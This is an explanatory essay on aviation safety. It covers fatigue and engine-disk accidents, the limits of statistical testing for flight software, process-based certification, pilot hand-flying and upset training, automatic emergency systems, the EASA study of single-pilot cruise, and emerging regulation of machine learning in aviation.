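On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane with the other 94 people on board. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, averaging 24 minutes each.

FAA's *Boeing 737-200* describes how the glue in the joints between the skin panels failed, leaving the rivets to carry the load. Small cracks grew at many neighbouring rivets and then suddenly joined up. This is called widespread fatigue damage, and a calculation for a single crack, like the one above, can badly overestimate the time left before failure.

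Boeing had expected a tear in the skin to stop at the next reinforcing strap and the skin to then flap open, which would release the pressure safely and make the damage obvious, so the special inspections for older 737s left out the skin. In 1987 the FAA ordered inspections of one pair of joints, although Boeing had recommended checking others, including the one that failed.

Fuselage cracking depends mainly on the number of flights, and Aloha's schedule allowed about 38,000 flights between heavy inspections, compared with about 25,000 under Boeing's recommendation. Aloha's interval was shorter in flight hours, at 15,000 rather than 20,000, but its flights were about half as long as Boeing had assumed. Inspectors had also missed cracks in one of the joints the FAA had told them to check. Poor records left it unclear whether Aloha had done the eddy-current inspection badly or not at all.

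US rules require full-scale fatigue tests to show that widespread damage won't occur within an aircraft's planned life. FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) added a limit of validity for existing types as well. This is the number of flights or hours for which the evidence supports the maintenance programme. Airlines can't fly an aircraft beyond this limit unless the manufacturer justifies an extension. Flight Safety Foundation's *Crackdown on Fatigue* traces the rule to the Aloha accident 22 years earlier and reports that manufacturers had up to five more years to develop the inspection programmes.

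### Flaws inside engine parts

If an engine disk, the heavy wheel that holds the blades, fails, no other part can carry its load. The engine casing can't contain the pieces of a burst disk, so safety depends on making the disk from sound metal and replacing it before it fails.

On 19 July 1989, the front fan disk in the tail engine of United 232, a DC-10, burst during cruise. Fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, which left the pilots without normal flight controls. They steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines and reached Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. The crash killed 112 of the 296 people on board.

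Excess nitrogen in the titanium had left a hard, brittle spot in the disk when it was made nearly 20 years earlier. The manufacturer's tests missed the flaw, and a fatigue crack grew from it. United's mechanics inspected the disk with fluorescent dye 760 flights before the accident but missed the crack, which was probably about half an inch long by then. US investigators blamed inadequate attention to human limitations in United's inspections. The disk failed after 15,503 flights, short of its life limit of 18,000, which assumed metal without such a defect.

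In 2023 Pratt & Whitney found a similar problem before it killed anyone. Contaminated metal powder had gone into engine disks for many Airbus A320neos, and the impurities could start cracks early. The warning came from failures in service as well as tests. A disk in an older type of engine supported by Pratt & Whitney had burst on takeoff in 2020, and a part in one of the newer engines failed on takeoff in 2022. Both crews stopped on the runway. The FAA then ordered ultrasonic inspections. Pratt & Whitney's parent company, RTX, expected an average of about 350 aircraft to be grounded at any time from 2024 to 2026 while airlines waited for inspections and new parts.

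### UPS 2976

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 tore away from the wing as the aircraft lifted its nose for takeoff at Louisville. All three pilots and 12 people on the ground died. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that one of the injured died 51 days later. Boeing's annual statistics give 14 deaths because accident statistics normally count only deaths within 30 days.

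Each engine hangs from a pylon, and two metal loops, called lugs, hold the back of the pylon to the wing. A round bearing sits inside the lugs. Fatigue cracks started all around a grease groove in the bearing's outer ring and eventually split the ring in two. The broken ring changed how the load fell on the lugs, which also cracked, and both lugs broke on takeoff.

The table below combines the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* with Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), which covers the May 2026 public hearing.

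| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Boeing receives its first report of a broken ring, with a bent lug |
| 2007 | Mechanics find a broken ring and a cracked lug on an MD-11 with only 6,058 flights. Boeing decides this is not a safety issue |
| 2008 and 2011 | Boeing recommends a bearing without the groove, in letters that do not mention lug damage |
| 2014 | Boeing asks to delay the first special inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and the FAA agrees |
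| October 2021 | UPS carries out its last detailed visual inspection of the mount that later failed |
| November 2025 | The aircraft crashes after 21,043 flights |

Boeing believed that if one lug broke, the other would hold, much as it had believed that the 707's spar would survive a broken strip. An early analysis had classed the lugs, but not the bearing inside them, as critical to safety, although a broken bearing could damage both lugs.

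Information about the problem was scattered. Investigators found ten earlier bearing failures on MD-11s, of which operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. UPS told investigators it had not required the more detailed bearing inspection because Boeing had said a failure would not endanger a flight. Boeing had put the procedure in its maintenance manual but not in the approved schedule, which would have made it compulsory (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*). After the crash, UPS found broken rings on three of its remaining MD-11s.

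Under the original schedule, UPS would have had to inspect the lugs at least 1,143 flights before the crash. Whether that inspection would have prevented the crash depends on how large the lug cracks were and whether it could have found them. MD-11s have been allowed to fly again since May 2026, but their operators must now replace the bearings every 4,000 flights, a return to safe-life for a part that is hard to inspect. UPS has retired its MD-11s. The NTSB hopes to publish its final report by May 2027 (NTSB, 2026).

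### How much safer have structures become?

Nobody seems to publish a long-run rate for structural failures, but a minimum count gives a rough idea. At least six fatal jet accidents from 1977 to 1989 began with broken structures or engine disks:

- Lusaka, Aloha 243 and United 232
- American 191, a DC-10 that lost an engine at Chicago in 1979 after improper maintenance, killing 273 people
- a Far Eastern Air Transport 737 that broke up over Taiwan in 1981 because of corrosion
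- Japan Airlines 123, a 747 that crashed in 1985 after a faulty repair, killing 520 people

If airlines made about 10 million jet flights a year in that period, the rate was about 0.05 per million flights. For 2016 to 2025, the clear cases among Boeing's 31 fatal accidents are UPS 2976 and Southwest 1380, whose fan blade broke from fatigue. Two in 270 million flights is about 0.007 per million, a fall of roughly 85%. If the risk had been the same in both periods, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The size of the fall is much less certain, because both counts are small and may be missing some accidents.

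In absolute terms, this is a reduction of only about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, far less than the reductions since the 1960s from better engines or from fewer flights into terrain. But by 1977 manufacturers had already learned from the Comet. About 20 of the first-model Comets flew, and if they averaged 1,000 flights each, two fatigue break-ups give a rate of 100 per million. The Comet was one badly flawed type, so this rate isn't a fair baseline for all early jets, but it does suggest that much of the benefit of testing came from keeping dangerous designs out of service, which accident statistics can't measure.

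The gains may have levelled off, but accident counts can't show whether they have. If such accidents average two per decade, there is a 14% chance of a decade with none, even without any improvement. Inspection records are more informative. At Aloha, at United and on other MD-11s, cracks or broken parts could have been found years or hundreds of flights before the accident. Better crack calculations alone would probably not have prevented the Aloha 243 and United 232 accidents, because the inspections failed.

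## Why is automation harder to prove safe than an engine or a wing?

The dangerous faults in automation are mostly design errors. They exist from the first flight but have an effect only in rare combinations of circumstances, which tests can easily miss. Cracks and engine wear, by contrast, develop through processes that engineers can speed up, measure and repeat. Regulators want system failures that would destroy an aircraft to be limited to about one in a billion flight hours, and no practical test can confirm that complex software meets that standard. They therefore judge flight software mainly by how carefully its makers developed it.

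### Metal, engines and software

| | Structure | Engine | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fails? | Metal cracks or corrodes | Parts wear, overheat or break | The system does what its designers specified, but this is wrong for the situation |
| Random or built in? | Mostly gradual damage, sometimes made worse by a design error | Mostly wear and chance damage | Sensors fail at random, but errors in software and requirements are built in |
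| Can a test reproduce it? | Yes, by loading the part repeatedly | Usually, on a test stand | Only if the testers think of the right circumstances |
| Is there a warning? | Usually a crack that grows over thousands of flights | Often heat, vibration or metal in the oil | Often none, because false data can look valid |
| Must a person respond? | Mechanics must find the damage, often with several chances | The crew must fly on the remaining engines | The crew must often respond within seconds |

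Software does not wear out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, explains that software failures seem random only because the situations the software meets are unpredictable. The computers on Qantas 72 would have reacted the same way whenever similar data spikes arrived 1.2 seconds apart, but such spikes were extremely rare.

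Engineers can also test a structure with heavier loads than it will carry in service. If a wing holds at 150% of the greatest expected load, it should hold at 100%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software usually offers no such margin, because a tiny change in its input can completely change its output. On the 737 that crashed at Amsterdam, the autothrottle would have kept holding speed at a radio height reading of 28 feet, but could cut the power at 26 feet.

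### Where "one in a billion" comes from

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance to manufacturers, traces the target to British regulators who worked on Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows.

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. Such accidents should therefore happen less than once in ten million hours.
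3. An aircraft has perhaps 100 possible system failures that could destroy it. Sharing the allowance equally gives each of them one in a billion hours.

The FAA calls such a failure "catastrophic" and also requires that no single failure can cause one. The limit for a "major" failure, the rating Boeing gave to a failure of MCAS, is one in 100,000 hours.

The catastrophic limit is less strict than it sounds. If every aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly as likely as the limit allows, together they would cause one crash per ten million flight hours. Jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing, so system failures alone would cause about eight crashes a year. Boeing reports an average of 3.1 fatal accidents a year from all causes, so real systems must be much safer than the limit requires.

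A manufacturer can often show that hardware meets the target by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts, such as the two engines of an ETOPS aircraft. This works because each part fails often enough for the manufacturer to measure its rate. A software design error has no such rate, so the same calculation can't be done for software.

### How many hours would a test take?

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*^(−*rT*). This chance is 5% when *rT* is about 3, so after *T* hours without a failure, one can be 95% confident that

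*r* < 3/*T*

Showing that an engine meets the 180-minute ETOPS limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours requires 150,000 engine hours (3/0.00002) without a shutdown. Fifty twin-engine aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate that many engine hours in six months.

Showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. All the Western-built jets that Boeing counts have together flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959. At the 2025 rate, the world fleet would need 38 years to fly 3 billion hours, and a change to the software could mean starting the count again.

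Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter case, a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They considered someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *T* hours without failing. Under their assumptions, that person should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at *T*/(*T* + *t*). After a 1,000-hour test with no failures, the chance of running another million hours without one is therefore only about 0.1%. Someone with good prior reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but very little of that confidence would come from the test.

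Even these calculations may be too optimistic, because they assume that future flights will resemble the test. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs perfectly for 35,040 hours, then fails on 29 February 2020. The day before, the formula would have given 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 11,680 hours.

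### Can engineers shorten the test?

One option is to fix each fault as it appears and predict how much reliability will improve. But the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, almost 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

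Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote, as redundant sensors do. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), 27 versions of one program each received a million test inputs. Multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team, so different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Voting still helps, but much less than it would if the errors were independent.

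Testing can't easily establish how much a second version helps, either. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would have only about an 8% chance of catching even one joint failure.

Faster computers now make huge simulated tests possible. In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that this has eased the problem of how long testing takes, but the result depends on whether the simulation is accurate. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, for example, left out the other alarms that a false sensor reading would set off.

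Testing can work for some slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system handling one input a day could be tested to this level in about 16 months, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls, however, handle at least ten inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, but probably not in all.

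### Checking the process instead

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and relies on what it calls development assurance. For software, the main standard is DO-178C, published in 2011, which changed little in the core of its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes how the older version works:

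1. The manufacturer works out what could happen if the software fails, and gives it a level from A (the aircraft could crash) to E (no effect on safety).
2. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. DO-178B has 66 for level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D.
3. The developers write detailed requirements and link each one to the code and the tests. People outside the development team must check some of this work.
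4. At level A, the tests must come from the requirements but also exercise the code's branches thoroughly. If they never reach some piece of code, either a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

None of these objectives measures how often the software fails. According to DO-178C, meeting a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure probability but accepting "some other, insufficient method" because nobody could prove that software met it.

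Rushby asks how more evidence that software is correct can support a claim that it fails less often. One answer, which Littlewood and Strigini also favour, is that careful checking raises the chance that the software has no dangerous fault at all. For example, 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years fly 90 million hours. If a type of failure occurs on average once in a billion hours, there is about a 9% chance that the fleet will experience it at least once in that time. Being 91% sure that the software has no dangerous fault would therefore protect the fleet at least as well over its life.

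That goal is much more realistic, but it requires knowing how often the checks miss a fault. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had not collected this evidence, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

### When the software does what it should

Daniels and Tudor report that, as of 2022, no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to meet its requirements. In the accidents where software played a part, the requirements themselves were usually wrong.

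At Warsaw in 1993, an A320 ran off the end of the runway. Its spoilers and thrust reversers, which help it slow down, deployed late because the software required weight on both main landing gear legs. At São Paulo in 2007, another A320 overran after the pilot pulled only one thrust lever back to reverse. The software required both levers to be at idle or reverse before deploying some of the equipment that slows the aircraft.

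MCAS, the 737 autothrottle at Amsterdam and the A330's computers on Qantas 72 also worked as specified. The MAX's alert for disagreeing sensors was a partial exception, because it did not work as Boeing had intended. Another was the Malaysia Airlines upset in 2005, when a software anomaly contributed to the upset but the aircraft landed safely.

Daniels and Tudor recommend mathematically proving that code meets its requirements, and computers can now check such proofs. (Tudor's company sells a tool for this.) MCAS would have passed because its code met its requirements. The same methods can expose gaps and contradictions in requirements, but they can't show that pilots will respond within four seconds.

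Assumptions about pilots are especially hard to check. In its guidance, the FAA considers it infeasible to assign a probability to crew or maintenance errors. The manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a failure if they can recognise it and the response isn't too demanding. A safety calculation can therefore use a failure rate of once in 100,000 hours for a sensor and zero for the pilot.

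The 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to check such assumptions with pilots and human factors specialists, and in complex cases confirm them in a simulator or in flight. It also fulfills a requirement to document how long pilots take to respond, which Congress set in a law passed after the MAX crashes. This makes a wrong assumption easier to catch, but the pilot's response still enters the calculation as a yes or a no.

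### How strong is the software's record?

The service record is better evidence than any test. If jets with software developed to these standards had flown a billion hours without a crash from a coding error, the formula above would put the rate of such crashes below three in a billion hours for all the aircraft's software combined. The Concorde calculation allowed 100 in a billion for all systems. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the situation is more satisfactory than Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993.

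A good record for past software doesn't prove that the next program is safe. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes, that is about 95%. The estimate applies only if the next product resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

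Rushby suggests that some of the success has causes other than the standard. A few experienced companies write most of this software, aircraft designs change slowly, and investigators examine every accident. A new company, or one using a very different technology such as machine learning, might follow the same rules and get worse results.

### Do wings and engines meet the same target?

The FAA's target of less than one failure in a billion hours applies to the aircraft's systems. Separate rules cover the main structure and bursting engine disks, so manufacturers don't have to show that a wing meets the target. The two fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 that began with broken structures or fan blades amount to about three per billion flight hours, assuming an average flight of 2.4 hours. That figure covers many different parts, whereas the target applies to one type of failure at a time, but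 it still shows that structures are not far safer than software.

Littlewood and Strigini also point out that traditional reliability calculations for hardware left out design errors. Engineers assumed that a simple design, or one that had changed little, was almost certainly right. The Comet's windows and the 707's tail were exceptions. Both had design errors from the first flight that the manufacturer's tests had missed. Structural safety also depends on people, since mechanics have to find cracks just as pilots have to notice mode changes.

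Structures have a lasting advantage over automation because extra strength can protect against errors that nobody has thought of. The closest equivalent in automation is to limit the harm a function can do when it is wrong. Boeing originally limited MCAS's movements much more tightly, for example, but later raised the limit. Britain's nuclear industry took a related approach. Under its guidelines in the early 1990s, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice meant adding separate backups.

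## Do better training, better design or more automation reduce the risk?

All three probably prevent some accidents, but there is little direct evidence of how many. Pilots are better at what they have practised recently, though no study appears to show by how much extra hand-flying practice lowers the accident rate. Regulators have acted on much of the design advice from 1996, but the automation modes remain numerous and hard to follow. Automatic emergency functions make most sense when pilots have only seconds to act or can't act at all. Manufacturers want to go further and leave one pilot alone at the controls in cruise, but a 2025 study for the European regulator concluded that nobody can yet show this to be as safe as having two.

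### More flying by hand

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) recommended giving pilots more opportunities to practise manual flying, and testing it directly in training and checks. The FAA took nine years to turn this into full guidance, AC 120-123, which is advisory. Werfelman (2022) reported in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* that when the draft came out, the FAA was still concerned about "vulnerabilities of flight crew automation management".

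The FAA wants airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary passenger flights, including, at least periodically, the whole departure and arrival. It also wants pilots to practise with different combinations of flight director and autothrottle. The captain decides case by case, considering the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's condition. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never hand-flying at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number, and nobody seems to have such evidence.

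The case for more practice rests mainly on the simulator studies of recent flying, which compared different pilots rather than the same pilots under different policies. An airline could randomly assign some of its pilots to extra hand-flying and test both groups a year later, but none appears to have published such a trial.

Hand-flying practice on passenger flights also gives the other pilot more to do and to watch. In observers' notes on normal flights, PARC/CAST found that hand-flying at a bad moment was a major factor when poorly rated crews got into difficulty during takeoff and climb. It was not a major factor during descent and landing, where it appeared in only 3.9% of the poor ratings. This supports letting the captain decide when to fly by hand.

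Pilots can't practise everything by hand-flying on scheduled flights either. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, airliners normally have to use automatic altitude control because they fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. Pilots therefore have to use a simulator to practise hand-flying at cruising height, the situation that the crew of Air France 447 could not handle.

### Stalls, upsets and surprises

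In 2009 a Colgan Air propeller airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, after its captain responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls, and fifty people died. Since March 2019, US rules adopted after that crash have required airline pilots to practise in a simulator recovering from full stalls and upsets (extreme pitch or bank angles) and flying by hand without reliable speed readings.

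The accident record is too short to show whether this training works. In the ten years or so before the deadline, US airlines had two fatal accidents in which the pilots' inputs put a working aircraft into a stall or dive, Colgan 3407 and Atlas Air 3591. They appear to have had none between the deadline and the end of 2025. If the training had no effect and the earlier rate continued, we would expect about 1.4 such accidents in that time, with about a 25% chance of none. The earlier rate is also probably too high, because the count starts with the crash that prompted the rule.

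Bad upset training can contribute to accidents. In 2001, American Airlines 587, an Airbus A300, flew into another aircraft's wake, and the first officer moved the rudder back and forth so hard that the tail fin broke off. The crash killed 265 people. The NTSB listed parts of the airline's upset training and the sensitivity of the A300's rudder controls as contributing factors.

The FAA also acknowledges that pilots know many of the standard simulator exercises by heart, so good results may not reflect their skill. It recommends adding unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight director, autothrottle or guidance from controllers. Casner and colleagues similarly found that pilots handled familiar emergencies much worse when the emergencies came as a surprise.

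Airlines can choose such exercises using their own flight recordings, pilots' reports and observers' notes. European regulators promote a version called evidence-based training. It should work better for common errors than rare ones, since a single airline may never record a sudden takeover in cruise that goes badly. But an airline's reports sometimes do contain a warning. Air France crews had reported iced speed probes before Air France 447 crashed.

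Teaching pilots how the automation works may matter as much as practice at the controls. In PARC/CAST's analysis of descents, approaches and landings, lack of knowledge was associated with nearly 40% of poor ratings for handling automation and more than half of the adverse outcomes. When observers credited a crew's good performance to knowledge, the crew had avoided an adverse outcome in more than 90% of cases. But the observers had seen how each flight turned out, which may have influenced how much they thought the crew knew.

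### What happened to the design advice

PARC/CAST also checked what had become of the FAA's 1996 recommendations.

| Recommendation in 1996 | Status in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Review airliner autopilots for dangerous behaviour and update the rules | Done, with a new rule in 2006 |
| Update the rule on cockpit warnings | Done |
| Check new cockpits for features that lead crews into error | US and European rules published |
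| Encourage better terrain warnings | Done; TAWS became compulsory |
| Standardise autopilot controls, mode names and displays | Hardly addressed for airliners |
| Investigate fully why people made errors in accidents | Done only case by case |
| Change air traffic procedures that don't suit automated aircraft | Attempted, with incomplete success |

Several of these changes address problems seen in earlier accidents. Under the 2006 rule, an autopilot must not create a hazard when a pilot pushes against it, as happened at Nagoya. The cockpit must also show the current mode, armed modes and automatic mode changes, and a switch's position doesn't count as showing the mode. The rule on warnings requires urgent alerts to reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The rule on crew error requires equipment to behave predictably and, where practicable, to help pilots catch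 their mistakes.

These rules mainly affect new designs, so they spread slowly. In 2020 Congress required airliners approved after December 2022 to meet current standards for crew alerts. Boeing had not obtained approval for the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 by then, and Congress exempted them. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

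The main advice not yet followed is to simplify the modes. In 2013 PARC/CAST recommended better training and procedures in the short term, and fewer, simpler modes with clearer feedback in the long term. The FAA addressed the short-term advice in AC 120-123, but no rule limits the number of modes. Standardisation is also difficult. PARC/CAST thought that comprehensive changes to existing aircraft might be unrealistic, and that complete uniformity could hold back better designs.

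Small design changes can remove a specific source of confusion. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the A320's display to show vertical speed in four digits, so 3,300 feet per minute no longer looks like 3.3 degrees. The absence of a similar crash since then is weak evidence that the change worked, because nearly all earlier mix-ups between the two had been harmless. Comparing the number of mix-ups before and after the change would be a better test, but nobody appears to have published those figures.

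Clearer displays would also help only some crews, since pilots can read a mode correctly and still not know how to respond, as at Nagoya. That is a reason to reduce the number of modes as well as label them better.

Automation could also explain why it is disconnecting, which it didn't do on Air France 447. Airbus has since developed a backup that gives pilots a usable speed when the normal readings fail. In steady, level flight, the wing's lift equals the aircraft's weight, so a computer can estimate the speed without the Pitot probes:

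*V* = √(2*W*/(*ρSC*))

Here *W* is the weight, *ρ* the air density, *S* the wing area and *C* the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack. Using the standard sea-level density for *ρ* gives a speed close to the one pilots normally see on their displays. Because of the square root, a 4% error in *C* changes the speed by only about 2%. But the backup relies on angle-of-attack sensors, which can freeze too, as they did on the A320 that crashed near Perpignan.

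### Automatic responses to emergencies

Automation can respond to a warning sooner than a pilot. The designers of TCAS assume that pilots begin a climb or descent within five seconds of an instruction. At the usual 1,500 feet per minute, another five-second delay reduces separation by 125 feet. On Airbus types whose autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, the pilots only have to monitor it.

Automatic escape from terrain is harder to bring to airliners. US Air Force F-16 fighters have had it since 2014, and the air force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. A similar system might have saved the Airblue flight near Islamabad, whose crew did not respond effectively to 21 warnings. But a fighter can wait until the last moment because it can pull up sharply. The radius of a pull-up is *v*²/((*n* − 1)*g*), where *v* is the speed and *n* the load in multiples of normal weight. The F-16's system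 pulls 5 g. An airliner pulling 1.5 g at the same speed needs a radius eight times as large, so it would have to start much earlier, and more of its pull-ups would be unnecessary. Terrain warnings have also sounded on airliners that were in no danger, and an automatic system would have made each of those aircraft climb suddenly.

The case for an automatic emergency descent is stronger. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In 2005 the cabin of Helios Airways 522, a Boeing 737, failed to pressurise after takeoff from Cyprus. The pilots lost consciousness, the autopilot kept the plane flying until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died. On the Airbus A350, the autopilot can begin a descent to breathable air if the crew doesn't respond.

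Some small aircraft can also land themselves. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020, for a single-engine Piper. A passenger can start it with a button, or it starts automatically if the pilot stops responding. It chooses a runway based on the weather, remaining fuel and runway length. It broadcasts its plans by radio, lands the aircraft and brings it to a stop.

Its first reported use in an emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The two pilots, the only people on board, put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. The aircraft landed safely near Denver. According to the operator, the pilots were conscious throughout and chose to leave the system on, so this was not a case of incapacitation. One success is also little evidence of reliability. Based on this landing alone, Littlewood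 and Strigini's formula would put the chance of success next time at two in three, although the test flights before approval justify more confidence.

Airliners have landed automatically since the 1960s, but their crews still select the runway, set up the approach and lower the flaps and wheels. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* describes Airbus trials that went further, in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed by itself while the pilots kept their hands just above the controls.

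### One pilot in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on all jet airliners. On long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth so that the others can sleep. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations" (eMCO), in which one pilot of a two-person crew flies alone in cruise while the other sleeps. They argue that existing automation makes long stretches of cruise manageable for one person, and that ground support, new cockpit systems and monitoring of the pilot's health could make up for the absence of the sleeping pilot. They also see eMCO as a possible step towards airliners with a single pilot.

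European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes in cruise while the other flies. Under the new concept, a pilot would be alone for much longer, in shifts of about two and a half hours.

EASA commissioned Dutch and German research centres to study the idea. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The table compares what a second pilot does with the substitutes they considered.

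| What the second pilot does | Possible substitute | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is ill | Cameras, eye trackers, heart monitors | Less accurate than a colleague, who takes about 90 seconds on average |
| Catches errors | Automatic checks, or checking one's own work | Automatic checks would cover only some predictable tasks |
| Takes over | A sleeping pilot, who gets 15 minutes to wake up fully | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes |
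| Lets the other leave the seat | None during the shift | Healthy pilots need the toilet every two hours or so |

The experiments had mixed results. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. In another scenario, a pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only when the other pilot returned and they went through the decision together. The sleep experiment had few participants, so finding no difference in performance doesn't show that the two arrangements are equally safe.

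If one pilot falls ill while the other sleeps, the backup system would have to notice the problem, keep the aircraft safe and wake the other pilot. Rutten and colleagues put the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million, but don't state the unit. If the figure is per flight hour, the backup could fail in no more than one in 1,000 such cases to keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion flight hours, the limit for a catastrophic system failure. Partial incapacitation, such as confusion, is harder to detect.

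Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding the concept unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems, so nobody outside those companies could judge how well the systems would work. But the burden of proof lies with the manufacturers, because they are proposing to remove a safeguard.

The savings are uncertain too. The aim is to carry fewer pilots on long flights, but the researchers expected no such savings unless regulators also let crews work longer shifts, and they found no sign of plans to allow this.

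Pilots' unions oppose the idea outright. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told ICAO that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but can't compensate for removing one of the pilots. Besides workload and illness, it named fatigue and security as risks. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the unions' campaign in December 2026. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the president of the largest US pilots' union argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the load and take over if one falls ill. Both the unions and the manufacturers have a financial interest in the outcome, but the study supports the unions' main objections.

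It is less clear whether fatigue is an argument for or against the new arrangement. The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) reports that 76% of 7,200 pilots surveyed for the European Cockpit Association, another pilots' group, had briefly nodded off on duty in the previous month. Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, but if the figure is even roughly right, a pilot flying alone would sometimes fall asleep with nobody there to notice. The new arrangement would also give pilots more chances to sleep properly, though Rutten and colleagues could not say whether pilots would end up less tired.

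EASA paused its work on single-pilot operations in June 2025. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, cockpits would first need systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups.

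### Rules for machine learning

Some of those systems may use machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The usual assurance methods don't fit such software well, because developers can't trace each part of a trained network back to a written requirement. EASA has therefore developed "learning assurance", which covers how developers choose the data, train the system and show that it works on cases it wasn't trained on.

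In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act. The agency sorts AI systems into three levels by how much human involvement they require. At level 1, AI helps a person gather information or decide. At level 2, it can make decisions or act under human oversight, and at level 3 it works with little or no real-time human intervention.

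The November proposal covers only levels 1 and 2. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA already applies its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

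The systems EASA showcased in September 2026 included a cockpit assistant called FOR-DEC AI. Its maker says it helps crews compare options and spot uncertainty, while the pilot still decides. Such a tool might have helped the pilot who chose the wrong airport in the simulator, but only if it had not made the same mistake or led the pilot to stop checking.

In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that extends to level 3, including operations where the human is remote or absent. The guidance is exploratory and doesn't authorise airliners to fly that way.

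The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which does not create binding rules, favours starting with lower-risk uses and working within existing safety requirements. It also separates systems that finish learning before approval from those that keep learning in service. A system that has finished learning can build up a safety record like any other software, but one that keeps learning may come to behave differently from the version its record is based on.
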